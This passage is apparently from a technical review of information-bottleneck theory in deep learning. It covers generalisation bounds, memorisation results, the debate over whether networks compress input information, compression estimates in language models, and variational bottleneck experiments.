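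The background constants in these bounds are disputed. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2023), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, observe that one of them contains H(φ|S), the randomness left in the encoder once the training set is known. Added to I(φ;S), this gives H(φ), the encoder's full entropy. Adding noise during training lowers I(φ;S) but may not lower H(φ), so this usual way of limiting information need not improve the bound. Sefidgaran and colleagues also argue that another factor can grow exponentially with the entropy of the representation.

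The experiments of Kawaguchi and colleagues give the combined measure moderate support. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best version of the sum correlated at 0.85 with the gap in loss. The corresponding representation term alone reached 0.71, and information in the weights alone reached at most 0.29. The advantage nearly disappears under rank correlation, where the sum scored 0.86 and I(X;Z) averaged over layers scored 0.85. In a smaller experiment that held I(X;Z) roughly constant, the plain sum had a correlation of only 0.02. Rescaling the weight term to the average size of the representation term, a step that is not in the theorem, raised this to 0.41, compared with 0.38 for the representation term alone.

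### Description length

Sefidgaran and colleagues replace mutual information with a *description length*, the number of nats needed to write down a network's predictions or representations for a batch of training and test inputs together. For example, a threshold classifier labels a number between 0 and 1 as positive if the number exceeds some cut-off. If half the inputs are positive, each prediction carries 0.69 nats about its input, however many examples there are. A bound that adds this up over 10,000 training examples comes out above 1. But a single cut-off can label 20,000 training and test points in only 20,001 ways, so describing all the predictions together takes at most 9.9 nats, and their theorem limits the average gap to 0.045.

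Description length here means the KL divergence from a *prior*, a distribution that may depend on the inputs but must treat training and test examples alike. A reference model from before fine-tuning meets this condition, so the theorem applies to the KL penalty when the task is to choose one answer from a fixed list. With 10,000 training prompts, 10,000 test prompts and an average divergence of 0.01 nats per prompt, there is a 95% probability that test error exceeds training error by at most about 0.20.

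A simpler argument bounds the gap between training and test error at about 0.14, before sampling noise. A divergence of 0.01 nats from the reference model can change the average probability of a wrong answer by at most 0.07, on training and test prompts alike, and the reference model has no gap on average because it never saw the data. The same limit prevents training error from falling more than 7 percentage points below the reference model's, so the guarantee reduces plasticity. The argument also requires the divergence to be small on both the training and test prompts.

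For representations, their bound on the average gap is

> 2 √((2C + K + 2) / n)

where K is the number of classes and C is the description length of the representations of all n training inputs and n test inputs. With ten classes, 10,000 training examples and C at 50 nats, the bound is 0.21. The fixed Gaussian of the variational bottleneck is a poor prior here. A representation that identifies one of ten classes needs about 2.3 nats per input, so C would be around 46,000 and the bound would be useless. Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore allow a different prior for each label, which removes the charge for information about the label itself. Priors of this kind, learned during training, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 2.5 points over the fixed Gaussian.

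*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) connects description length to Kawaguchi and colleagues' extra term, I(φ;S). An encoder is a function of its weights, so I(φ;S) cannot exceed the average number of bits needed to write those weights down. To estimate that number, Yang, Shi and colleagues imagine a sender who transmits the training labels in blocks, coding each block with a network trained on the earlier ones. The receiver can repeat the training, so the sender need not transmit any weights. The *regret* is the total length of this code minus the length of the same labels coded with the final network. They prove that, under certain conditions, the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights.

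Across 540 CIFAR-10 networks, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap in loss, compared with 0.25 for an estimate of the information in the weights. A strong correlation would be likely whatever the reason networks generalise, because the regret is close to the gap itself, measured on smaller training sets. Each block is new data for the network that codes it, so the regret is mostly loss on unseen examples minus loss on training examples.

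The theorem that bounds test error in terms of regret adds little support. Its proof uses a code that must also specify which examples were in the training set, which alone takes nearly 20,000 bits when the training and test sets have 10,000 examples each. Anyone who knows the split can write down a labelling that is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. The bound therefore allows 100% test error even when the regret is zero. Yang and colleagues also assume that the trained weights leave considerable uncertainty about the training labels, a condition that fails under strong memorisation.

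### Random labels and the information in weights

Achille and Soatto tried to derive compression of activations from compression of weights. In their model, random noise multiplies each weight, and noisier weights hold less information. They proved that, for a single layer and under simplifying assumptions about the inputs, the noise level largely determines the sum of the information the activations carry about the input and the statistical dependence among the activations. In a layer with many inputs, noise of about 10% on every weight allows roughly 2.3 nats per unit, while noise of about 130% allows roughly 0.23.

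Their measure depends on how precise the weights are and does not directly measure what they learned. Kawaguchi and colleagues object that it counts only the added noise and ignores how the weights depend on the training set. For the hand-set copying network described earlier, the true I(S;W) is zero although the activations keep everything. The link between weights and activations holds for precision, but not for information about the training data in the sense of Xu and Raginsky. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) explains when the two measures agree. If information in the weights is the KL divergence from a prior, it equals the mutual information only when that prior is the distribution of trained weights over all possible training sets.

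The same measure correctly predicted when networks would memorise random labels. Achille and Soatto trained networks on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels and added a penalty of β to the loss for each nat of information in the weights. Fitting one random label among ten lowers the unpenalised loss by 2.3 nats and requires about 2.3 more nats in the weights, so memorising should lower the penalised loss only when β is below 1. Three different architectures stopped fitting the random labels as β rose past about 1. The measured information rose by about 3 nats per example as the labels went from correct to completely random.

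With real labels, the networks could still fit the data over a wide range of β above 1. A genuine pattern needs to be stored in the weights only once and lowers the loss on every example it covers, while each random label has to be stored separately. A penalty on weight information therefore favours patterns that many examples share. This helps prevent the network from learning one-off coincidences, but a spurious feature that appears in thousands of examples takes as little information to store as a genuine one.

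In *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020) focused on one part of I(S;W), the information the weights hold about the training labels beyond what the inputs already imply. They proved that a network with little of this information must fail to fit many noisy training labels. Their example replaces 80% of the labels on a set of handwritten digits with random wrong ones, so a high training error is good. On average, a network with none of this information has a training error of at least 80%, and one with a single bit per example has a training error of at least 40.5%.

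Their analysis also shows why adding data with noisy labels may not tighten the Xu–Raginsky bound. If a network stores one bit of label noise per example, I(S;W) grows in proportion to n, and the bound stays at 0.59 or above however large the dataset.

Harutyunyan and colleagues limited this information with a second network that predicts the classifier's gradients, the signals that drive its weight updates, without using the current example's label. In one version, the classifier learns only from the predicted gradients. On the corrupted digits, its training accuracy stayed near 20%, the share of correct labels, and it did well on clean test digits. Networks with dropout or weight decay, two standard forms of regularisation, exceeded 20% by memorising false labels and generalised poorly. The mathematical support is weaker than the experimental result, because the guarantee requires the second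 network not to depend on the training labels, but in practice it learns from gradients computed with those labels.

### When accuracy requires memorisation

Memorising labels is harmful when most of them are false, but it can be the only way to get rare cases right when their labels are true.

Suppose 20% of the data belongs to 2,000 rare kinds of example, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. Each kind has its own yes-or-no label, which nothing about the other kinds helps to predict. A training set of 10,000 examples will contain about 736 of these kinds exactly once and miss another 736 entirely. Three learners that handle the common 80% perfectly would then perform as follows:

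| Treatment of rare kinds | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores every label it has seen | 0% | 3.7% | 3.7 points |
| Stores a label only after seeing the kind twice | 3.7% | 7.4% | 3.7 points |
| Always guesses | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The learner that retains nothing about the rare kinds has no generalisation gap but the highest error. The learner that does not memorise single examples has the same gap as the one that memorises everything, but twice the test error.

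Feldman (2020) proved the general version in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* If a learner fails to fit an example that is the only one of its kind in the training set, its expected test error rises by at least the expected frequency of that kind. In the table, guessing gets 368 of the 736 single examples wrong, and each adds 1 in 10,000 to the error rate, which makes up the 3.7 points. The effect is large when the data have a long tail, with many rare kinds that together make up a substantial share. The learner cannot tell whether a single example is mislabelled, but with two possible labels, storing it still lowers expected error as long as such labels are right more often than wrong.

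Feldman's result concerns labels, which are relevant to the task. In *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) built tasks in which an accurate learner must also retain irrelevant details. In one of them, each example is a long string of bits from one of many clusters. A cluster fixes the bits at certain positions and leaves the rest random. A learner that has seen only one member of a cluster cannot determine which bits are fixed, so it has to keep nearly the whole string to recognise the next member. They proved that any sufficiently accurate learner produces a model that reveals an amount of information about the training examples proportional to their number times their length, and that most of this information is about random bits.

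These results are compatible with the Xu–Raginsky bound, which applies to any data distribution but assumes that the model holds little information about its training set. The bound does not guarantee that such a model can be accurate. Feldman, and Brown and colleagues, prove that no such model is accurate on particular distributions where many kinds of example appear only once. An accurate learner on the long strings holds far more than 2 nats per example, so the Xu–Raginsky bound exceeds 1 and does not constrain the learner's generalisation gap, which may still be small.

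The bit-string task also exposes a difficulty for the bottleneck. Someone who knew the true distribution could discard the random bits without making prediction worse, as the minimal sufficient representation does, but a learner with one example per cluster does not yet know which bits are random. With several examples from each cluster, it could compare them, keep the positions that always agree and drop the rest.

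## Whether networks discard input information as they train

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed in 2017 that ordinary networks discard irrelevant input information on their own late in training, and that this is why they generalise. If they were right, a penalty on retained information would only strengthen what training already does. Later experiments found that whether networks discard information depends on the type of network and, even more, on how researchers measure information. Some networks lose input detail as they train, but others generalise well while losing almost none.

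### The 2017 experiment

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on an artificial task with 12 bits of input and a yes-or-no label. There are only 4,096 possible inputs, and the two labels are about equally common. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2, and the hidden units used the *tanh* function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

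To estimate how much a layer retained, they divided that range into 30 equal bins. For each of the 4,096 inputs, they recorded which bin each unit's activation fell into, and treated the list of bins as the layer's state. Inputs that gave the same list counted as indistinguishable. The layer holds all 12 bits about its input if every input gives a different list, and 1 bit if the inputs split evenly between two lists.

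They then plotted each layer on the *information plane*, a chart with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical. In this task, a full copy of the input has an I(X;Z) of 12 bits and an I(Z;Y) of about 1 bit. A minimal sufficient representation has the same I(Z;Y) but an I(X;Z) of only about 1 bit.

The layers went through two phases during training. In the short *fitting phase*, they gained information about both the label and the input. In the much longer *compression phase*, they lost information about the input while keeping most of what they had about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to stochastic gradient descent, which computes each weight update from a small random sample of the training examples. Once the training error is low, the updates are mostly noise, and the two argued that this noise removes irrelevant detail from the layers.

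Even in this experiment, compression sometimes removed relevant information. In networks trained on only 5% of the inputs, about 205 patterns, the second phase also reduced the layers' information about the label.

### How growing weights can look like compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, traced the compression phase to the tanh function. They explained the effect with a model of a single unit that multiplies its input by a weight and applies a function to the result. Weights tend to grow during training. When the weight is tiny, a tanh unit's outputs all lie close to zero and fall into a few bins. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over all the bins, and the measured information rises. When the weight becomes large, the unit *saturates*, meaning that nearly all its outputs are close to −1 or 1. These outputs fall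 into the two end bins, so the measured information drops.

The widely used ReLU function outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. It has no upper limit, so a larger weight spreads the positive outputs over ever more bins. For an input drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and bins one-fifteenth wide, the measured information in bits is:

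| Weight | tanh unit | ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

The values in the tanh column rise and then fall towards 1 bit, as in the two phases reported in 2017. But the tanh unit loses no information about the input at any weight, because different inputs always give different outputs. Anyone who could read the output precisely enough could work out the input.

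In full networks, Saxe and colleagues found compression with tanh units but not with ReLU or purely linear ones. They also rejected the other two parts of the 2017 account. The compression phase still appeared when they computed every update from the whole training set, which removes the noise that was supposed to cause it. They saw no evident causal link between compression and generalisation, since each occurred in some networks without the other.

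One of their results does support the bottleneck account. When only part of the input was relevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part. This happened during fitting, not in a separate phase afterwards, and the total information about the input could keep rising throughout. For example, a layer might begin with half a bit about an irrelevant feature and end with 1 bit about the label and nothing else. Its I(X;Z) would then have doubled, even though it had discarded everything irrelevant. The information plane would not show this loss, because its horizontal axis combines relevant and irrelevant information.

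In the public review of Saxe and colleagues' paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the group "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did show two phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount this exchange in *Information Bottleneck* and summarise a review of later experiments. Of the 21 studies reviewed, six observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi wrote one of the six that did not, on ensembles of infinitely wide networks.

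### Infinite and constant information

Much of the disagreement arises because, for many networks, the true value of I(X;Z) cannot be used to tell whether they discard input information. Suppose the input is continuous and a tanh unit computes its output exactly. Each further decimal place of the output reveals another decimal place of the input, or about 3.3 bits of information, and the decimal places never end. The mutual information is therefore infinite before, during and after training.

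With a finite list of inputs, the mutual information is finite but usually constant. In a network with random starting weights and tanh units, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations. Each of the 4,096 inputs in the 2017 task therefore produces its own activations, and every hidden layer holds 12 bits of information about the input throughout training.

Binning the activations gives an estimate of information that changes during training, but the estimate depends on the bins. A layer of two units with 30 bins each has only 900 possible states, so its measured information cannot exceed about 9.8 bits. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that the 2017 plots show the information in the binned activations rather than the activations themselves. The next layer receives the activations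 before binning, so it can use differences that the bins hide.

Lorenzen and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins, and the results depended on the number of bins. With 30, a later layer of the ReLU network seemed to hold more information about the label than an earlier layer that supplied all its input, which is impossible.

Researchers have made the quantity meaningful in two ways, both of which change the network instead of the measurement. Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) added random noise to the output of every unit, which made very similar activations indistinguishable within the network itself. In these noisy networks, information about the input sometimes fell during training, and this happened when the activations of inputs from the same class formed tight clusters.

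If a unit's activations within a class and the noise added to them are normally distributed, with standard deviations s and σ, the unit holds ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²) bits about which member of the class it received. When σ is 0.1, shrinking s from 1 to 0.1 reduces this from 3.3 bits to 0.5. This information is actually lost, because the noise now hides most of the remaining differences between members of the class.

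Lorenzen and colleagues instead limited the precision of the network. They rounded every activation to one of 256 values during training as well as measurement, so later layers received only the rounded values, and they could compute the mutual information exactly. They ran the 2017 task 50 times with each activation function:

- The output layer showed both fitting and compression with tanh and with ReLU.
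- With tanh, only the last hidden layer compressed, and the earlier ones stayed nearly constant.
- With ReLU, no hidden layer compressed.

Compression in the output layer is weak evidence for the theory. As a binary classifier becomes confident, it gives nearly every input one of two answers, so the information its output carries about the input approaches 1 bit regardless of what the hidden layers retain.

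Lorenzen and colleagues trained ReLU networks on handwritten digits. A network that narrowed to two units showed slight compression and reached about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and their measured information stayed at its maximum in every layer but the last. The networks that retained more information were more accurate, although the two-unit layer also limited what the narrow network could learn. So, at least on this task, networks do not need to compress the whole input to generalise well.

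### Clusters, noise and generalisation

Late in training, a network's activations for all the training examples in a class often converge towards a single point, a process called *neural collapse*. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, argue that this clustering explains both the compression phase, in which a network loses information about its inputs, and *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to do well on new data only much later.

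Their central quantity is the within-class variance, which measures how widely the activations of one class scatter around their average. They measure it over all possible inputs, and divide by the overall scale of the activations so that larger weights do not change it. One theorem bounds test error. For two equally common classes, where each class's average lies a distance m on the correct side of a boundary through the origin and the variance is v, the error is at most

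> 1 / (1 + m²/v)

With m at 0.5, reducing the variance from 0.25 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 50% to about 4%.

A second theorem limits the superfluous information, which is what the representation holds about the input beyond the label. After adding a little noise of spread σ to the activations, they show that

> I(X;Z|Y) ≤ within-class variance / (2σ²)

in nats. With σ at 0.01, a class with a spread of 0.1 gives a limit of 50 nats, and one with a spread of 0.01 gives a limit of half a nat. Sakamoto and Sato choose the noise for the analysis, and halving it quadruples the limit. Unlike the noise in Goldfeld's networks, it plays no part in training, so the theorem again concerns a blurred version of the activations.

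They also explain why collapse can come late. Under their assumptions, the time needed to fit the training data does not depend on weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, but the time needed for collapse is inversely proportional to it. This explanation relies on weight decay instead of the random updates in the 2017 account, and it does not require tanh units.

In Sakamoto and Sato's main experiment, a ReLU network learned handwritten digits from starting weights eight times the usual size, which delays generalisation. It reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy rose only as the within-class variance fell, and was 88% after 100,000 steps. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. Estimates of superfluous information also fell at roughly the same time. These estimates are less reliable, because Sakamoto and Sato first reduced the variables to four dimensions,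 and some of the results were negative, which mutual information cannot be. A separate measure of statistical dependence showed the same trend.

In this account, compression tracks generalisation because tighter clusters produce both, so removing information by some other means would not necessarily improve test accuracy. The theory also has to carry over from training examples to new ones. The guarantee for that step can be very weak for a deep network, because it includes the product of the sizes of all the layers' weights.

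In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks that lose more information also form tighter clusters. They trained about 500 models of eight architectures on image and text classification, and compared the finished models instead of following each through training. In half of the setups, the training loss penalised information in a noisy layer, and the network could adjust its own noise. In the other half, the network multiplied its activations by random noise of a fixed strength. They also proved that this second kind of noise keeps the mutual information finite for common smooth activation functions.

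Overall, the models with less information about the input had looser clusters, the reverse of what Goldfeld's results suggest. The single-unit formula above shows how this can happen. A spread of 0.1 with noise of 0.1 gives 0.5 bits, and so does a spread of 1 with noise of 1. A network can retain little information about the input either by pulling each class together or by adding enough noise to obscure the activations, but only pulling each class together produces tight clusters.

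Low information was not a reliable sign of good generalisation either. Among the networks trained with an information penalty, those with a lighter penalty kept more information and were more accurate, because the strictest settings left the models unable to fit the task. In the networks with fixed noise, accuracy was only very weakly related to information. The correlation between information and the looseness of the clusters also changed sign with the training setup. It was −0.54 in a setup that underfitted, 0.27 in one that generalised normally and 0.37 in one that overfitted. Adilova and colleagues suspect that generalisation influences both information and clustering, but they have not tested this causally.

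Reversible networks, in which each layer's input can be reconstructed from its output, have little capacity for neural collapse, yet they have generalised as well as the best networks of their time. Clustering can help a network classify new inputs but isn't necessary.

### Two other ways to look for compression

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replaced I(X;Z) with a quantity that fell during training for all five activation functions they tried, including ReLU. The quantity is based on *synergy*, the information that input features provide only in combination. For each feature, they measured how much it reveals about the network's output on its own, and how much all the other features reveal without it. They averaged these amounts over the features, after reweighting the outputs to emphasise correct predictions. A low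 average means the output depends on the features jointly.

If the input is two random bits and the output copies the first, the average is 0.5 bits. If the output is instead 1 only when the two bits differ, the average is zero, because neither bit alone reveals anything about the output. Yet in both cases the output holds 1 bit of information about the input. A network that moved from the first rule to the second would therefore show compression on this measure without discarding any information.

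The new quantity also compares only inputs with outputs, so it cannot show whether the hidden layers lose input information. Westphal and colleagues still estimate it by binning in their main experiments, although they repeat the results with another estimator. When they fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, to classify news articles, the paths varied widely between runs.

Most of their evidence on generalisation concerns a different measure. They trained image classifiers of eight depths on randomly cropped and flipped photographs, and estimated how much each model's output depended on the photograph and the random change in combination. Models with more of this dependence tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance, with a correlation of −0.79. They tested the quantity that falls during training less extensively. It stayed high in networks that failed to learn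 because strong adversarial changes had corrupted their inputs, and fell in networks that learned properly.

In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output in a trained image network, which avoided estimating mutual information. Their measure, *recoverability*, is the share of the variation in the patches that the reconstruction captures on new images. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

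The study covered nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Excluding layers that process a single position at a time, recoverability in seven of the nine fell from almost perfect at the start to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the final layer. Much of this drop follows from the design of the network. A layer that receives more independent variation than it has output channels has to lose some of it. In networks that alternate between different types of layer, this mismatch predicted recoverability better than depth did.

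To isolate the effect of training, the same patches were run through layers with random weights. The trained layers preserved more information than the random ones in some architectures and less in others. Training changed several properties of the weights, and these changes had opposing effects. Copying only the directions to which a trained layer responds into random weights tended to raise recoverability, while copying only the relative strengths of those responses, or how often each unit is active, tended to lower it.

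Recoverability differs from Shannon information because it depends on the reconstruction method, and a better method might recover more. It also gives extra weight to the features of a patch that vary most. It compares each layer with the one just before it, while the information plane compares each layer with the original input. The main results relate recoverability to layer design and training, not to accuracy on new data. They show that a network's narrowing layers can discard a great deal of detail even when training does not generally increase the amount discarded.

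### Compression in language models

Conklin and colleagues brought the two-phase claim to language models. Binning every unit is impractical when a layer has thousands of them, so they used a coarser estimator. It works as follows:

1. Rescale each activation vector to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its size.
2. Choose 100 random points on the sphere of possible directions.
3. Share each vector out among the 100 points, giving larger shares to the points closest to it in direction.
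4. Average the shares over all the vectors in a layer, and compute the entropy of the result.
5. Repeat this for only the vectors that belong to one input, such as one particular word, and subtract the average of those entropies from the overall entropy.

The difference estimates how much information the activations contain about the input. Averaging it over all layers and dividing by 6.6 bits, the largest entropy that 100 points allow, gives a score between 0 and 1.

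The estimator also needs enough examples of each input to average over. A language model's input is the whole preceding text, and most long texts occur only once. Conklin and colleagues therefore replace the whole text with its last one to four *tokens* (words or word fragments), and the target with the same number of following tokens. The one-token version measures what the activations retain about the current token, not the whole prompt.

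With these approximations, they followed the OLMo2 models, whose developers released copies saved at many points in pre-training. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters first gained information about both input and output, then slowly lost information about the input as the improvement in prediction began to level off. The 7-billion model showed the same pattern with 50 reference points instead of 100, and on three different collections of text. The model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but then wavered and drifted away from optimal compression.

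Conklin and colleagues suggest that small models have difficulty compressing. But in another family, Pythia, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still gaining information near the end of training. They attribute this to data. The Pythia models were trained on only about 7.5% as much text as the OLMo2 models, so a large model may be undertrained and a small one may have less to compress. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result. A better test would vary size and data separately.

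The second phase did not always meet the ideal of discarding input detail while keeping the information needed for prediction. When Conklin and colleagues measured single tokens, information about the input fell while information about the output held steady. With three or four tokens, both fell. They suggest that longer stretches of preceding and following text are so alike that a model cannot compress one without also compressing the other.

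### What closeness to the bound measures

Conklin and colleagues judge whether a model has compressed optimally by dividing its information about the output by its information about the input. They treat a ratio of 1 as the bottleneck bound, the limit set by I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z). This limit holds for every representation, but they acknowledge that it is looser than the true bound. They could compute the true bound numerically only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, and assumed that a straight line approximates it closely enough in the range where the models lie.

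When the target is noisy, there may be no representation that comes near that line. Suppose the input is a fair coin toss and the target is a report of it that is wrong 11% of the time. A full copy of the toss holds 1 bit about the input and half a bit about the target, a ratio of 0.5. Discarding some of the information about the toss can raise the ratio, but never above 0.61. The next token is also uncertain given the current one, so a model's distance from the line partly reflects how unpredictable language is. Since the text is the same for all the models, the ratio can still be used to rank them, but it doesn't show how much further they could usefully compress the input.

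The estimates are also very small. The highest value for information about the current token in any finished model was 0.15 on Conklin and colleagues' scale, or about 1 bit. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take up to 15.6 bits. A hundred reference points in a space of thousands of dimensions miss most fine detail, so a fall in this estimate might mean that activations have become less separated by token while the detail remains readable. Conklin and colleagues say they aim to compare models on the same data, not to recover the true entropy.

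Across 47 models from six families, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks, so one ranking accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other. Information about the current token had a correlation of −0.38 with the scores, and information about the output had almost none (0.08). The ratio did not predict how well models follow precise instructions (0.07).

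Two other results indicate that better models retain more of some kinds of information. The better models devoted a smaller share of their information to the current token but a larger share to the tokens just before it. Benchmark scores also correlated much more strongly with the amount of information models held about which of two answers people preferred (0.76) than with compression.

None of this establishes that compression improves performance. Conklin and colleagues did not vary compression while holding the rest of a model's training fixed. Better data or longer training could raise both a model's scores and its ratio. The 47 models are also not fully independent cases, because those within a family share much of their data and training methods. The team proposes using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which saved copy of a model to choose, but leaves testing both uses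 to future work.

### Irrelevant detail that survives to the output

Direct tests of what models retain have found a great deal of irrelevant information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three models that process both images and text, and asked them to say in one word whether a particular object was present. They then trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict other facts about the picture from the model's internal activations or from its *logits*, the scores it gives each possible next token.

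On artificial scenes of coloured shapes, the internal activations revealed nearly everything the team looked for, whether or not the question mentioned it. The two leading logits, for "yes" and "no", revealed little beyond the answer and some signs of how blurred or noisy the picture was. But a few dozen of the leading logits were enough to recover many other details. For the model Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy at identifying properties of the object in question was:

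| Property | Guessing | Internal activations | Two leading logits | Leading logits, one per layer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12% | 85% | 14% | 84% |
| Shape | 33% | 100% | 37% | 87% |
| Size | 50% | 89% | 56% | 73% |

The probes recovered the object's colour and size even when the question did not mention them. On ordinary photographs, probes could tell from a larger set of logits whether a person was present, with 92% accuracy, even when the question was about something else. Fedzechkina and colleagues treat this as a privacy risk because some commercial services let users see the 20 highest logits. With only those 20, the probes did worse but still beat guessing on many properties.

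These findings are compatible with those of Conklin and colleagues, because an estimate of about 1 bit can fall during training while the activations still hold far more detail than the answer needs. But these findings rule out a strong version of the bottleneck account, in which a trained model has removed everything its current prediction doesn't require.

A probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe may recover an object's size from the activations even though the model's scores for "yes" and "no" barely depend on that size. Protecting a model against a spurious feature only requires that its answers not depend on that feature, and input compression is one way to achieve this.

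A general-purpose model can also benefit from keeping information that the current question doesn't require. The bottleneck objective has a single fixed target, but a user may next ask about the colour or number of objects in the same picture. A model that had kept only the answer "yes" to the first question would have to process the picture again.

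## Experiments that add a bottleneck to the representation

Researchers can test whether compression causes better generalisation by training the same network with and without a limit on what its representation keeps. Most of these experiments report that the limit improves generalisation, usually by a small amount, but few separate the effect of the information penalty from the effects of the other changes that come with it.

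### How a bottleneck layer works

A variational bottleneck layer replaces a network's exact activations with noisy ones, and adds a charge to the training loss for activations that stand out from the noise. For each input, it works as follows:

1. The encoder, meaning the part of the network below the layer, outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each unit.
2. The layer draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian and passes on z = μ + σε.
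3. The rest of the network predicts the target from z.
4. The training loss adds β times the KL divergence of each unit's Gaussian from a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The noise enters separately in step 2, so gradient descent can adjust both μ and σ. The fixed Gaussian does not depend on the input, which makes the KL term an upper bound on I(X;Z). For one unit it equals, in nats:

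> ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A unit with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every input has no penalty and conveys no information. If the mean is instead 0.95 for one class and −0.95 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the two classes hardly overlap and the penalty is 1.20 nats. When the classes are equally common, knowing the class lowers the prediction loss by almost 0.69 nats, so this unit reduces the total loss only if β is below about 0.57. Encoding a detail that doesn't help prediction always increases the total loss, so training should let the noise cover it.

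Adding such a layer gives the network new weights, often makes it narrower at that point, and introduces both noise and a KL penalty. A comparison with the plain network, like the maze experiment of Goyal and colleagues, cannot separate the effects of these changes. A better control is the same layer with β set to zero, which removes the penalty, so training can shrink σ until the noise no longer hides any information.

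### Small training sets

Alemi and colleagues first tried the layer on handwritten digits. The layer reduced the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced it only to 1.34%. The network with the layer made 25 fewer errors than the plain network on a test set of 10,000 images, but we can't tell from this whether it had stopped using any particular spurious feature.

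Fine-tuning a language model on little data is a more promising use for a bottleneck. The model already computes many features of a sentence, most of them irrelevant to any one task, and in a small dataset some will match the labels by chance. In *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Mahabadi and colleagues (2021) placed a bottleneck layer between a pre-trained model's sentence representation and its classifier. On seven small datasets, it generally did better than dropout, weight decay and Mixout, which randomly swaps some weights back to their pre-trained values during training.

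Mahabadi and colleagues also trained models on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The bottleneck improved results on 13 of 15 datasets from other sources. This test was somewhat easier than it sounds, because they tuned the settings for each dataset on labelled examples from it. Someone who deploys a model on unfamiliar text usually has no such examples.

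Unlike most studies of this kind, the one by Mahabadi and colleagues examined a known spurious feature. The people who write sentence pairs for inference datasets tend to leave clues in the second sentence, so a classifier can guess many of the labels without seeing the first. Mahabadi and colleagues trained a probe to predict the labels from each model's representations of the second sentence alone, and it did worse on the bottleneck model. So at least one kind of spurious information had become harder to extract. This is odd, since the clues help predict the labels in the training data and the objective rewards keeping them.

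When Mahabadi and colleagues removed the KL penalty by setting β to zero but kept the layer, more than half of the improvement in accuracy remained. That part must come from the extra weights, the narrower representation or whatever noise was left. The penalty caused the rest, and causal results like this are rare.

### A penalty on named concepts

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compared models of equal capacity to control for network size. To classify a photograph, each model first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from those concepts. The concept scores can carry extra information. For example, a wing-colour score of 0.83 instead of 0.81 might indicate something about the background, and the classifier can learn to use it. This is called *concept leakage*, and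 it makes the model's explanations misleading.

Galliamov and colleagues penalised the information that the concept scores carry about the photograph, applying two versions of the penalty to seven types of model. On a set of bird photographs, class accuracy rose in all 14 comparisons, by between 0.4 and 4.7 percentage points. In a smaller comparison on another image set, accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points for two of the model types. But on photographs of animals, accuracy rose in six comparisons, fell in seven and stayed level in one, so the paper's claim that the penalised models "consistently outperform" the originals is too strong for that dataset.

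Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information in the concept scores and report less leakage. Leakage is close to what the bottleneck account means by irrelevant detail, although it covers any surplus information rather than one identified spurious feature.

In one of the two versions, class accuracy could improve without any help from compression. β appears in that version's loss only as a factor of 1 − β on the terms for predicting the concepts, so raising β gives the concepts less weight and the class relatively more. On the animal photographs, this version predicted the concepts less accurately in all seven comparisons, as one would expect if training had put less weight on them. The other version is a better test of compression because it keeps an explicit estimate of the information and subtracts nothing from the concept loss. Its results are similar. The experiments lack a comparison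 with a different regulariser, such as noise of a fixed strength on the concept scores.

### Bottlenecks inside attention

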